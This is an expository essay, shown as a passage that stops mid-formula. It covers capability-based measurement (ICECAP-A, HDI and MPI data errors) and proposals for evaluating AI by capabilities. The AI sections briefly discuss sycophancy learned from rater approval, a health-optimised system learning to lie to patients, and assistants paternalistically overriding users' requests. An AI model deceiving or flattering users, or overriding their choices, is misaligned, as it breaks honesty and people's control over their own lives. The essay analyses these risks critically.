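Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013), in *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument*, worked out how much each answer should count. Interviewers visited a random sample of British addresses, and 413 people, about half of those eligible, completed the task. Each person read 16 descriptions of imaginary lives and picked the best and worst thing about each life. Each description gave one level for every attribute, such as full independence with little love or friendship.

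A level that people often pick as best and rarely as worst gets a high value. The researchers estimated the values with a statistical model that allowed for some people choosing less consistently than others. They then rescaled the values to add up to 0 for someone at the lowest level on everything and 1 for someone at the highest.

| Attribute | Level 1 (none) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (full) |
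|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability: feeling settled and secure | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.192 | 0.222 |
| Attachment: love, friendship and support | −0.024 | 0.096 | 0.189 | 0.228 |
| Autonomy: being independent | 0.006 | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.188 |
| Achievement: achieving and progressing | 0.021 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.181 |
| Enjoyment: enjoyment and pleasure | −0.003 | 0.069 | 0.154 | 0.181 |

If a wheelchair raises someone's autonomy from level 2 to level 4 and changes nothing else, their score rises by 0.188 − 0.084, or 0.104. Over ten years, that is worth about one year of full capability, which an economist can compare with the wheelchair's cost. The values also give more weight to gains for people who have least. Going from no attachment to a little adds 0.120, about three times as much as going from level 3 to level 4.

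By 2013 researchers were using ICECAP-A in 16 studies in Britain, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. It has since been used in a trial of a treatment for knee pain. *An analysis of the complementarity of ICECAP-A and EQ-5D-3 L* compares it with a standard questionnaire that covers only health.

The scores still depend on preferences, but these are the public's preferences between kinds of capability, not how pleased a patient is. The average also hides a disagreement. Flynn and colleagues found that 216 of their respondents cared most about attachment, while the other 197 put stability first, with autonomy close behind. Because the values are added together, the score can't reflect the view that losing one's friends is worse for someone who has also lost their home.

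Flynn and colleagues set the zero point at "no capability" rather than at death, partly because they wanted to identify people in very poor situations. But they also say that a dead person has no capability, so death also scores zero. If economists use the scores with death at zero, extending the life of someone at the lowest level on all five attributes counts as no benefit, however much that person wants to live.

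### Trusting the answers

Both questionnaires rely on people to judge their own options, and hardship can lower the standards they judge by as well as their desires. A woman who has never expected to go out alone may say she is completely independent. Asking about ability instead of satisfaction doesn't prevent this.

The wording of a question can make this problem worse. The British survey asked whether health limited people's activities "compared with most people of your age". A man of eighty who can barely climb the stairs may truthfully answer no. Anand, Santos and Smith mention this when they note that the group with the poorest capabilities was also the youngest, with an average age of 38.

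Personality also affects people's answers, or perhaps their capabilities. All five personality traits in the survey helped predict which group a person belonged to. Emotionally stable people may have more opportunities, or they may describe the same opportunities more cheerfully, and a single survey can't separate these explanations.

In the British survey, people who expected racial discrimination when they next looked for work were, surprisingly, slightly more satisfied with life, other things being equal. Anand, Hunter and colleagues suggest that these respondents may have been comparing their situation with their own past or with the lives of relatives in another country.

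Adaptation may also affect the ICECAP-A values. Lonelier respondents put less weight on attachment and more on stability and autonomy. They may have learned to do without company, or they may be lonely because they never cared much for it. If the first explanation is right, adaptation has influenced how much a capability counts as well as who seems to lack it. Flynn and colleagues recommend that later studies include more people with poor capabilities.

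Anand and his co-authors give several reasons for using self-reports. Economists already rely on what people say about their incomes, and people who have agreed to take part in a survey have little reason to lie. Adaptation is usually slow and incomplete, so the answers still carry information. Some questions, such as how safe a person feels, also have no objective answer to compare with. These reasons are good, but they are stronger for some questions than for others. An interviewer could check "I cannot afford it" against a household's budget, while the answer to "I am able to be independent" depends much more on what the person thinks independence is.

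### Agency and shame

Alkire and Jahan wanted the 2018 MPI to include work, safety from violence and empowerment. They and their colleagues went through the available surveys and tried 23 versions of the index, but it kept the same three dimensions and ten indicators. Many countries include some of the missing dimensions in their own poverty measures, where one national survey is enough, whereas a global index needs similar survey questions in dozens of countries.

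Empowerment is close to what Sen calls agency, a person's ability to pursue goals they value, including goals that do nothing for their own well-being. The Stanford entry's example is someone who gives up a promising career to fight for global justice in dangerous places. This person's life has become worse in terms of income and safety. An index of achievements is particularly bad at detecting agency because the figures could be the same for someone who lost a career and had to move somewhere dangerous.

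OPHI's list of missing dimensions has included "the ability to go about without shame" since 2007. The idea goes back to Adam Smith, who observed that a labourer in eighteenth-century Britain would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Sen used the example in *Poor, Relatively Speaking* to argue that the same capability can require different goods in different societies. A global index therefore can't measure this capability with a single list of possessions. It would have to rely on people's reports of whether they feel ashamed, and those who have come to accept their low status may say they don't.

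Agency and shame also differ between people who live together. The MPI gives each household a single score, which is defensible for a roof or a water supply. But a husband may make all the decisions, so even a well-designed question would need separate answers from him and his wife.

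## How much do data gaps and errors change the results?

Both indices also depend on whether the figures exist and how recent and accurate they are. Where a country has no usable figure, UNDP may estimate one. According to UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it based Liechtenstein's mean years of schooling on Austria's. For ten other countries, including Lebanon, Madagascar and Syria, it used a statistical model fitted to data from many countries. Such an estimate may be close to the true figure, but it is not evidence of what has happened in Syria's schools.

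### Three sources of error in the HDI

*Classification, Detection and Consequences of Data Error* (Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer, 2011) measured how reliable the HDI was for 99 countries from 1990 to 2006. UNDP still calculated the index as an arithmetic mean then, and sorted countries into three categories: low (below 0.5), medium (0.5 to 0.8) and high (0.8 and above). Other organisations relied on these categories. The drug company Merck, for example, offered discounts of up to 90 per cent to countries in the low category and 75 per cent to those in the medium category.

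The first source of error is that statistical agencies revise their data. In 2000, UNDP put Portugal's HDI for 1975 at 0.73, below Venezuela's. By 2006 it put the same figure at 0.79, well above Venezuela's.

To measure the effect, the researchers copied the original data by hand from old reports and obtained UNDP's revised data for the same years. They put both sets through the formula in force at the time, so that only the data differed. If *d*t is the gap between the two scores for year *t*, and there are *T* years, a country's error variance is

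*σ*² = (*d*1² + *d*2² + … + *d*T²) / (*T* − 1)

The square root, *σ*, is roughly the size of a typical revision. It averaged 0.026 and ranged from 0.004 for the United States to 0.069 for Syria. Poorer countries generally had larger revisions. Revisions to life expectancy were much smaller than those to literacy, income or school enrolment.

The second source of error is UNDP's changes to the formula. Wolff and colleagues applied the three formulas UNDP had used to the same revised data, and compared the latest formula's scores with those from the other two. *σ* averaged 0.072, nearly three times as much as for the first source. They acknowledge that "error" is a debatable word for this, because UNDP changed the formula to improve it, and suggest that the figure can also indicate how far future changes might move today's scores.

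They then calculated each country's chance of being in the wrong category, assuming that its true score follows a normal distribution centred on the published one. Brazil scored 0.792 in 2006, 0.008 below the high group's threshold of 0.800, and its *σ* from data revisions was a little under 0.025. That gives a 37 per cent chance that Brazil belonged in the high group. The chance of being in the wrong group was 50 per cent for Mauritius, which scored exactly 0.800, and almost zero for Norway. Adding up these chances gives an expected 10.4 misclassified countries from data revisions and 20.7 from formula changes, or 11 and 21 per cent of the total.

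The third source is the category boundaries, which UNDP left at 0.5 and 0.8 when it changed the formula. In 1990 the countries closest to the lower boundary were Morocco, at 0.49, and Egypt, at 0.50. Under the latest formula, their 1990 scores would have been 0.54 and 0.56, so keeping the original standard would mean raising the boundary to 0.55. By the same reasoning, the upper boundary would fall to 0.70. In 2006, 34 per cent of all countries and 45 per cent of developing countries scored between the actual and adjusted boundaries, so UNDP put them in a different category than the 1990 standard would have.

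This is the source of the study's headline figure of "up to 34%", which doesn't mean that UNDP had bad data for a third of the world. The figure depends on how the boundaries are redrawn. One referee suggested keeping as many countries as possible in their original categories, which would put the boundaries at 0.62 and 0.76 and change which countries count as misclassified.

### Effects on rankings and research

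Wolff and colleagues also simulated the 2006 ranking 10,000 times, adding random errors to every score to represent data revisions and formula changes. The average country moved nine places from its published rank, and the 95 per cent range was about 20 places in either direction. These figures probably overstate the problem, because formula changes account for 86 per cent of the combined variance and the simulation gives each country its own random error. A real formula change tends to move similar countries together, as happened with Morocco and Egypt, which leaves much of the ranking intact.

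Wolff and colleagues also repeated earlier studies that had used the HDI. One, by the economist Farhad Noorbakhsh in 2006, tested whether countries with low scores were catching up with others in the same category. The estimated speed of catching up roughly doubled when the researchers redefined the medium category as 0.55 to 0.70. Estimates of inequality between countries were 25 to 50 per cent higher under the first HDI formula than under the latest one.

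Errors also matter when a researcher uses the HDI to explain something else, such as foreign investment. Random error in an explanatory variable makes its effect look smaller than it is, by the fraction

*σ*² / (*σ*² + variance of the true scores)

The variance of HDI scores across countries was about 0.036. The average *σ*² was 0.001 for data revisions, which would make the estimated effect about 3 per cent too small, and 0.006 for formula changes, which would make it about 14 per cent too small. The largest distortions in these tests came from UNDP's choices of formula and category boundaries. A researcher can avoid most of them by using a single recalculated series and ignoring the categories.

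The study also found that composite indices have a modest advantage over dashboards. Errors in health, education and income were almost unrelated to each other, so they partly cancelled out in the average. Someone who reads the components separately faces larger errors. For example, one revision moved Mongolia's education index by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### UNDP's reply

Wolff and colleagues recommended abolishing the categories, partly because the boundaries might tempt governments to adjust their figures. UNDP's Human Development Report Office replied in January 2011, in a comment on an article in *The Economist* about the study. It said it had already revised its methods and that the new system, which divided countries into four equal groups by HDI, would update the categories whenever the formula or the data changed.

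Putting a quarter of countries in each group dealt well with outdated boundaries, because the groups stay the same size whatever the formula. It helped less with data revisions, because a country near a boundary could still be put in the wrong group.

UNDP then went back to fixed boundaries. The *Human Development Report 2014* (2014) derived them from the quartiles of the component indicators and set them at 0.550, 0.700 and 0.800, with the low group below 0.550. UNDP thereby gave up the automatic updating it had cited in its reply. If it changes the formula again, it will have to recalculate the boundaries or repeat the old mistake.

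Revisions also matter for countries near the boundaries between groups. UNDP has just raised India's score for 2023 by 0.007. A downward revision of that size would move Mexico and Peru, both at 0.802, out of the very high group, which starts at 0.800. These crossings get news coverage. Shen (2026), in *China enters very high human development group*, reports that China is the first country to have risen from the low group to the very high one. China's score of 0.813 is a little further from the boundary.

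### Old surveys and missing indicators

The global MPI has different weaknesses because it relies on one household survey for each country. For the 2025 edition, Alkire and colleagues used surveys of 109 countries, the oldest from 2013–14. About 38 per cent of poor people lived in countries with no survey from 2019–20 or later.

OPHI drops a country when its survey becomes too old, as it did with Syria in 2022 and South Sudan in 2023. War makes people poorer and surveys harder to carry out, so the global total probably misses some of the places where conditions are worst.

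To estimate how many people are poor, OPHI multiplies the poverty rate in a country's latest survey by a more recent population figure. Suppose the latest survey, in 2015, found that 40 per cent of a country's 10 million people were poor. If the population has since grown to 12 million, OPHI reports 4.8 million poor people instead of 4 million, assuming that the poverty rate has not changed. Alkire and colleagues call this "a strong assumption", but they see no better one that would suit every country.

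Some surveys also lack an indicator. OPHI then divides its weight among the other indicators in the same dimension, which can change who counts as poor. Bangladesh's 2022 survey didn't record cooking fuel, so each of the other five living-standards indicators had a weight of 1/15 instead of 1/18. Suppose a household has an undernourished member, cooks with wood, shares a toilet and has an earth floor. With all ten indicators, it scores 1/6 + 3/18, or exactly one third, which is just enough to count as poor. With Bangladesh's weights, it scores 1/6 + 2/15, or 0.3, and doesn't count as poor.

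A missing health indicator makes a bigger difference. If a survey has no data on child deaths, nutrition gets health's full third of the weight. Everyone in a household then counts as poor if one member is undernourished, even if the household has no other deprivation.

Surveys also differ in whom they weigh and measure. Nearly all of the Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys, which supply data for 51 countries, measure nutrition only in children under five, so a household without young children counts as well nourished even if an adult in it is starving. Most of the Demographic and Health Surveys, which supply data for another 44, also measure women aged 15 to 49. A country that switches from the first kind of survey to the second may appear to have more undernutrition simply because interviewers measured more people.

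Because of these gaps, OPHI gives everyone in a household the same score, which can make a person look worse or better off than they are. The 617 million poor children in the 2026 figures are those who live in poor households. Some of them may be healthy and in school, and some children outside the total may be badly deprived. OPHI also publishes results by the sex of the household head, but these can't show how a woman fares in a household headed by her husband.

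### Why the 2026 count rose

The number of people in multidimensional poverty rose by 51.5 million in the 2026 update. UNDP gives only a partial breakdown, so the figure for the 13 countries with new surveys is the total minus the figure for the other 95.

| Countries | Increase | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 95 without new surveys | 15.8 million | Newer population figures |
| 13 with new surveys | 35.7 million | Changes in poverty rates, population and indicator coverage combined |
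| All 108 | 51.5 million | |

About 31 per cent of the increase therefore comes from applying old poverty rates to larger populations. The other 69 per cent comes from new surveys, but UNDP doesn't say how much of it reflects worse living conditions. Population growth also contributed to this part, raising the number of poor people in Angola and Zambia even though the poverty rate fell.

Poverty did get worse in Nigeria, where both the poverty rate and the number of poor people have risen in the 2020s after falling in the 2010s. Both fell in Egypt, Nepal and Tajikistan. The 35.7 million is a net increase that includes such declines, so the total increase in the countries where poverty rose must be larger.

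The overall poverty rate rose from 18.3 per cent in the 2025 edition to 18.9 per cent now. Population growth at the same pace in every country would not have changed the rate. Faster population growth in the poorest countries could explain some of the rise, as could the slightly different list of countries, but the new surveys probably account for much of it.

An imaginary country shows what a full breakdown would involve. Its old survey found that 40 per cent of 100 million people were poor, and its new one finds 45 per cent of 110 million, so the count has risen by 9.5 million, from 40 million to 49.5 million. But the new survey measured adults' nutrition as well as children's. Without the adults' measurements, the new rate would be 42 per cent. Population growth at the old rate therefore accounts for 4 million of the increase, worse conditions for 2.2 million (2 per cent of 110 million),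 and wider coverage for 3.3 million.

*Overarching development deficit* (Mahapatra, 2026) dates the whole increase to 2025, but many of the people newly counted as poor may have become poor years earlier, at any time between their country's last two surveys. Falls in poverty are also reported late. UNDP's example of the fastest progress is China, where the poverty rate fell from 9.5 to 4.2 per cent between 2010 and 2014.

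### Dimensions that the surveys allow

OPHI excludes a country from the MPI if its survey lacks a whole dimension, so adding one such as safety from violence would mean losing every country whose survey doesn't cover it. The World Bank's multidimensional measure includes monetary poverty, which the MPI leaves out, as well as education and basic infrastructure, but unlike the MPI it leaves out health. Neither omission means the designers thought the missing dimension unimportant.

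Measuring even the current dimensions depends on continued funding. In January 2025 the United States halted its aid agency's funding for the Demographic and Health Surveys. The programme's online resources came back on an interim basis that July, but without new surveys, more of the MPI will be based on old data.

### Reporting the uncertainty

Wolff and colleagues quote the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who wanted economic statistics published only with an estimate of their error. OPHI does this for the MPI by publishing standard errors, which indicate how much a result might have differed if interviewers had visited different households. The calculation accounts for the sampling of clusters of neighbours, who tend to live in similar conditions. But standard errors cover only this sampling variation, so a large survey from 2014 can have a tiny standard error and still be a poor guide to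 poverty in 2026.

Comparisons over time also need a recalculated series. OPHI bases its country figures on the best data in each new survey, so they may not be comparable with earlier ones. To measure trends, OPHI applies the same definitions to the old and new surveys. Alkire and colleagues published such results for 88 countries in 2025. HDI comparisons over time should likewise use figures from the same edition.

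OPHI also provides free of charge the package it uses for the calculations, mpitb, which runs in the statistical software Stata, and researchers can get the data from most of the surveys. Someone who doubts the result for Nigeria could recalculate it using only the indicators that both surveys measured the same way.

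## Can capabilities set minimum conditions for AI systems?

A rule for AI systems could be less ambitious than a national index, which has to score every country, however poor the data. It could set a minimum that no system may push a person below, and leave the rest of the person's life to them. In *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Alex John London and the computer scientist Hoda Heidari built a rule of this kind from Sen's capability set and Nussbaum's list. They wanted a precise account of when an AI system benefits someone, partly because about half of the published frameworks for ethical AI don't mention benefit.

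### From resources to real freedom

London and Heidari start with Sen's formula from 1985 but write the conversion factors separately. A person has resources *x*, which include information and any AI system within reach. She has personal characteristics *c*, such as strong legs or the ability to read English, and she lives under social conditions *s*, such as the state of public transport and local customs. (In Sen's notation *c* described goods. Here it describes the person.) If she uses her resources in the way *f*, her functionings are

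*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

Her capability set *Q* contains every *b* she could reach. An AI system can change *Q* by changing the resources open to her, her characteristics or her social conditions, and London and Heidari call any such change an interaction. She doesn't have to be the system's user. For example, a program that rejects her job application interacts with her even if she never learns that it exists.

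Some lives in *Q* are so bad that nobody should have to settle for them. London and Heidari use a function *r* to rate each life on the basic capabilities, for which they suggest Nussbaum's ten, and a threshold vector *θ* that lists the minimum for each one. The person's *real freedom* is the part of her capability set that meets every minimum:

*Q*\* = { *b* in *Q* : *r*(*b*) ≥ *θ* }

The inequality has to hold for each capability separately, as in Nussbaum's theory.

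A second function, *v*, rates each life by the person's own goals. A writer may want long quiet hours at a desk, while someone else works only to pay for camping and fishing trips. Like *r*, *v* gives a list of numbers, one for each goal. One life beats another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. *M* is the set of lives in *Q* that no other available life beats.

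An interaction is morally permissible only if it meets two conditions:

1. If *Q*\* contained at least one life before the interaction, it must contain at least one afterwards.
2. For every life in *M* before the interaction, the person must still be able to reach a life that does at least as well on every goal.

The first condition is deliberately weak. It allows an interaction to remove many decent lives from a person's options as long as one remains, because people may reasonably give up some of them in return for something better. The second condition protects the lives the person cares about most. An interaction must meet both conditions to be permissible, but meeting them doesn't prove that it is.

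Meaningful benefit takes more, and a system can provide it in two ways. It can improve the person's real freedom, which matters most when it lifts someone over a threshold, as a program that plans aid routes after an earthquake might. Or it can advance her life plans, by making available a life that is better than one in *M* while leaving her a substitute at least as good for each of the others. A system that does neither may still add an option, which London and Heidari call a weak benefit. Their example is a smart speaker that lets someone play music without reaching for a phone.

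### An assistant in the kitchen

One of London and Heidari's cases is an older adult in the early stages of cognitive decline who has trouble planning and shopping for meals. This section calls her Ruth. The ratings below are out of ten and are invented to show how the conditions work. Health and control over her environment are the basic capabilities, each with a threshold of 5. Company and privacy are Ruth's own goals.

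| Life open to Ruth | Health | Control | Company | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, skipping meals | 3 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| At home, eating simple meals alone | 6 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| With her son's family | 8 | 6 | 7 | 4 |

All three lives are in *Q*, but only the last two are in *Q*\*, because skipping meals leaves her health below the threshold. The same two lives make up *M*. Neither ranks above the other, since one offers more privacy and the other more company.

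Suppose Ruth buys an assistant that plans meals, tracks what is in the cupboards and talks her through each recipe. She can now stay at home and cook for friends, a life that scores 7 for health, 8 for control, 7 for company and 9 for privacy. Her earlier options remain, so the assistant meets both conditions. The new life is also better than both lives in *M*, so the assistant is a meaningful benefit.

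Now suppose her son installs a different assistant, which she can't turn off and which reports her movements to him. She can still cook for friends, but the privacy score of any life at home falls to 6. The first condition holds, because she still has several lives above the thresholds. The second fails, because she used to have a life with a privacy score of 9 and none of the lives now open to her comes close to that. Adding up the company and privacy scores would have favored the assistant, because her best total has risen from 12 to 13.

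If Ruth could switch the second assistant off, her old life would still be available, so the second condition would hold. The assistant would also count as a meaningful benefit, because cooking for friends under observation gives her more privacy than living with her son and just as much company. But she must be free to use the switch. If her son threatens to stop helping her when she uses it, London and Heidari would call this coercion. They also distinguish unjustified paternalism (he puts her safety above the privacy she values more), deception (he hides how much the device records) and exploitation (someone uses her for material gain without regard to her goals). Domination is their general term for having enough power over a person's choices to get one's way regardless of what that person values.

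### Goals without a total score

London and Heidari replaced Sen's single-number valuation function with a list because a single number implies that a loss in any part of a life can be offset by a large enough gain in another. Many people don't think of their lives this way, and some followers of the philosopher Immanuel Kant believe it is wrong to treat certain interests of a person as things that can be traded away.

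The list also has drawbacks. Under the second condition, a loss to any one goal is enough to rule out a change. This forbids a change that gives Ruth much more company but slightly less privacy, even if she would gladly accept the trade, unless she can also keep what she had. The condition also applies to one person at a time. If two applicants could each have got the same job, even a fair decision denies one of them a life they value. London and Heidari leave the question of whose interests come first to a theory of justice.

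They also distinguish *v*, which reflects a person's informed and considered plans, from *u*, any other preference she might act on. Choosing by *u* does no harm when someone picks up a pencil to sign a form. They call it a breakdown in agency when someone chooses by *u* even though the stakes are high and *u* conflicts with *v*. Someone who knows that he sends regrettable messages when drunk might install software that stops him, which helps him act on *v* instead of *u*. The comparisons that developers use to train assistants probably record *u* more often than *v*, since a judge picking the better of two answers seldom has to think about life plans.

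But *v* is still a kind of preference. If a woman has thought about schooling and still doesn't care about it, the second condition doesn't protect hers. Only the first does, because its thresholds don't depend on anyone's idea of a good life. The first condition, the weaker of the two, is therefore the only part of the model that doesn't rely on preferences at all.

London and Heidari offer the model as a common vocabulary for ethicists and engineers. They do not intend the conditions to be programmed into a computer that checks compliance automatically, and they expect serious ethical and technical problems with doing so. An automatic check would require information about which lives a person could lead, including many she has never tried, and how each would serve goals she may never have put into words.

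Some details of the formulas also support their caution, because a program would apply the formulas literally even where a human reader could see what was meant. The thresholds depend on *c*, because a person with a very severe disability may be unable to reach the usual minimum. A system could therefore lower the standard it had to meet by disabling someone, unless the thresholds were fixed before the interaction. The formula for improving real freedom compares new lives with lives already in *Q*\*. If *Q*\* starts out empty, the formula cannot count a rescue as a benefit, though London and Heidari consider such rescues the most significant benefits.

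The model also describes a single moment. An assistant that does all of Ruth's planning may weaken her own ability to plan, and a comparison made on the day she buys it would not show this. London and Heidari do point out that a system's faults become dangerous when people rely on it for something important, even if the task seems as ordinary as shopping.

### Two scores and the data they need

Saptasomabuddha, Nath and colleagues did propose numbers, in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2025. According to *The Capability-Sensitive Framework for AI* in the You On AI Field Guide, their framework has two guardrails that resemble London and Heidari's two conditions. A "capability floor" forbids AI systems from pushing anyone below the threshold for an essential freedom, and a "life-plan ceiling", despite its name, guarantees that people keep workable ways to pursue meaningful goals.

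Each guardrail has a score. The Capability-Coverage Ratio measures how well a system maintains or expands access to capabilities such as health, education and political voice across the population it affects. The Life-Plan Alignment Score measures how much it supports or blocks people's ways of reaching their goals. A recommendation system that narrows what users see until they stop developing intellectually would score badly on the second measure, even if its users were satisfied.

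The Field Guide calls both scores computable and concludes that the framework shows capability-based evaluation of AI is technically feasible. Whether that is true depends on what data an evaluator can get. Computing the coverage ratio requires a list of capabilities and thresholds, a record of everyone the system affects, and a measurement of each person before and after. It also requires a comparison group, because people's health and education change for reasons unrelated to the system.

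It matters whether the evaluator follows the same people over time. Suppose the ratio is the share of people above every threshold, and 900 of the 1,000 people a system affects start above them all. If the system lifts 60 people above every threshold and pushes 40 others below at least one, the ratio rises from 0.90 to 0.92. The ratio has improved even though 40 people have lost an essential freedom, and the floor is supposed to protect every individual. Surveys of different people before and after would show only the improvement. The evaluator would have to publish the number of people who fell below a threshold as well as the ratio.

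The life-plan score needs information that official statistics don't contain. Somebody would have to ask people about their goals, find out which routes to those goals are open, and return years later. The questions must come before people start using the system, because once a recommendation system has narrowed someone's interests, the goals they report may fit the narrowed range. Combining several goals into one score also requires the weights that London and Heidari avoided. And a company that collected its users' life plans to protect them would hold the sort of information that Ruth wants to keep from her son.

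*CA-CI* (Roemmich, Martin and Schaub, 2026) addresses that privacy problem by combining ten core capabilities, the minimum for a dignified life, with the theory of contextual integrity. On that theory, a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of its setting. A record of Ruth's meals might properly go to her doctor but not to an insurer. The researchers too have to ask what level of risk is unacceptable.

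### A floor for the AI's conduct

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also call for a floor, but for how AI systems behave rather than how people live. They argue that people's aggregated preferences are the wrong target for AI, even when coherent and widely shared. For example, raters tend to reward agreement over correction, so training on their approval produces sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. They also cite an estimate that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to grow up properly. A system that faithfully represented every population's values would have to endorse physical punishment in some places.

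In their proposal, developers train a system for competence, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They want to test each of these against something other than approval:

- competence against results, such as whether a business plan leads to a working business
- accuracy against forecasting scores and tests of calibration, which check whether things the system calls 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time
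- honesty against the system's own internal probabilities
- lawfulness against how predictably and impartially rules apply

Beyond these minimum conditions, a system should adapt to local customs and to legitimate differences in values, such as how much people rely on their families in old age.

Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a limit rather than one more thing to maximise because they see a danger in judging AI by outcomes. Overstating how well a treatment works may lead patients to take it more reliably, so a system trained only on patients' health would learn to lie to them for their own good. If honesty were merely part of the score, a large enough health gain could outweigh the lie, whereas a fixed limit rules out the lie whatever the gain. Nussbaum uses separate thresholds for the same reason.

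These limits are easier to test than London and Heidari's thresholds, but they protect less. Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal decide what counts as competence. If Ruth's son is the user, an assistant that accurately reports her movements to him may be competent, honest and lawful, and nothing in the floor itself gives weight to what she loses. The test of lawfulness also concerns how predictable and impartial the rules are and not what they say, so a consistently enforced ban on women travelling alone could pass it. (Kazeev and Phan do not ask for blind obedience to unjust laws, which they treat as a separate problem.)

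They compare the floor to Rawls's primary goods because accuracy and honesty help with almost any goal. Sen's objection to primary goods then applies to the floor too. Accurate advice about a contract is of little use to someone who can't read it or can't afford to go to court, so two people can get equally good answers and end up with very different opportunities. A system that meets the floor may provide better resources without giving everyone more capability.

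### Thicker descriptions of value

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, share the doubts about preferences but don't propose a fixed minimum. They want AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value", which are structured records of what a person cares about and why. A ranking of options leaves out the reasons, so it looks the same whether someone puts career before family out of ambition or under social pressure. A written principle such as "be helpful" doesn't settle whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam, and a system may interpret it differently each time.

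The "stack" in the title runs from people using AI systems, through the companies that deploy them, up to the markets and democratic institutions that govern them. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes a count of daily active users for the platform, then advertising impressions, then quarterly revenue, and each step loses information about what the user wanted. Edelman and colleagues hope that a richer description would preserve that information from one level to the next. They cite London and Heidari's model as one example, because it distinguishes trivial help from help with a person's life plans.

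Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Edelman developed. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. People who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" later mentioned the chance to consult a trusted mentor, or the girl's own relationship with her faith. Participants then judge which of two considerations is wiser to follow in that situation, and an algorithm combines the judgements. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

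This is encouraging evidence that people with opposed views can accept such a procedure. It doesn't show that a chatbot would act on the result, because the method stops before that step. Edelman and colleagues also describe thick models as still mostly theoretical. These models limit what can count as a value without listing the right ones, which is closer to Sen than to Nussbaum, so they don't guarantee a minimum. If Ruth and everyone she knows think old people shouldn't expect privacy, a careful interview may only record that view in more detail.

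### The charge of paternalism

Critics of any of these proposals can ask what entitles a developer or philosopher to decide which capabilities people need, or which of their wishes reflect careful thought. An AI system that acts on such decisions may override its users' requests.

One reply is that guaranteeing people a minimum of opportunity doesn't oblige them to use it. Buccella (2022), in *“AI for all” is a matter of social justice*, argues that a just society must put its members in a position to acquire and exercise basic capabilities. Someone in that position can still choose not to exercise them. London and Heidari likewise see no reason to force time off on someone who could rest but finds fulfilment in long hours, though they accept that society may ban some very dangerous activities. This reply works well for judging how a system affects people's options, but it helps less when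 an assistant must either place the order a user has asked for or refuse.

For those cases London and Heidari look to the person's own goals. Their example is a man so absorbed in conversation that he boards a train going the wrong way, until a friend pulls him off. Such interference is justified only if

- the friend knows what the man would choose if he were informed and thinking clearly,
- the man is missing some fact that would change his choice,
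- there is no way to tell him in time, and
- the burden on him doesn't outweigh what he stands to lose.

They add that AI systems should generally not interfere in this way, because whoever interferes is likely to be too confident about what the other person values.

The third requirement is especially restrictive for AI assistants. A car that brakes for a distracted driver has no time to explain, but a conversational assistant can nearly always state the fact and let the user decide. Software that a person sets up in advance, such as a scam-call blocker, is less of a problem because she chose the restriction herself.

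The distinction between considered and passing preferences can still excuse interference, because a system can treat any refusal as passing. Edelman and colleagues warn that an assistant that tries to infer people's "true" values may project its own interpretation onto them. When a user says she wants to live healthily, they would have the assistant ask what she means, since she may care about enjoying exercise rather than about her blood tests. Asking is slower than inferring, but it lets her correct the assistant.

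It is still unclear who should set the thresholds. If the people affected set them, those with adaptive preferences may choose a minimum that is too low. Kazeev and Phan propose publishing the minimum with the reasons for it and letting affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They acknowledge that their reliance on external tests belongs to a particular tradition, but note that training on preferences has its own problem of authority, because it gives power to the raters a company pays.

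## Can an AI agent be built to increase what people are able to do?

London and Heidari wrote their conditions for people to reason with, not for a computer to check. Other researchers have given AI agents a number to increase, hoping that this will leave people with more options. Most of them began with a measure of influence that doesn't include well-being.

### Influence as an objective

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined an agent's *empowerment* as the most influence its actions can have on the state of the world some steps later. If *A* is the agent's next *n* actions and *S* is the state that follows them, then

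empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. An agent facing four doors to four different rooms has an empowerment of 2 bits, because its choice determines which of four states follows. If all the doors open onto the same corridor, its empowerment is zero. Empowerment can be calculated without knowing which room the agent prefers.

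This feature appealed to people who design assistants. An assistant usually infers a person's goal from their behaviour and then helps with it, which can go badly if the person acts clumsily, changes their mind or isn't sure what they want. It could instead raise the person's empowerment and leave the choice of goal to them. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues built an assistant of this kind, which simulated random moves by the person and favoured situations from which those moves led to widely scattered states.

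In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to larger environments. They measured *effective empowerment*, which is how much a person's actions influence future states, given how that person actually behaves. Their assistant learns to predict future states with and without knowing the person's latest action. The more that knowing the action improves the prediction, the more influence the action had, and the larger the assistant's reward.

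They tested the assistant in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A simulated cook, trained by imitation, prepared dishes while the assistant moved ingredients. The table gives the average scores.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred rewards | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
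| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant is the most useful comparison because neither older method clearly beat it in any kitchen. The new method clearly beat the random assistant, by a fifth to two fifths.

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between influence and success. Let *E* be effective empowerment, *J* the average reward people obtain, and *β* a number for how consistently they act on their goals. For a long enough horizon,

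√*E* ≤ (*β*/*e*) × *J*

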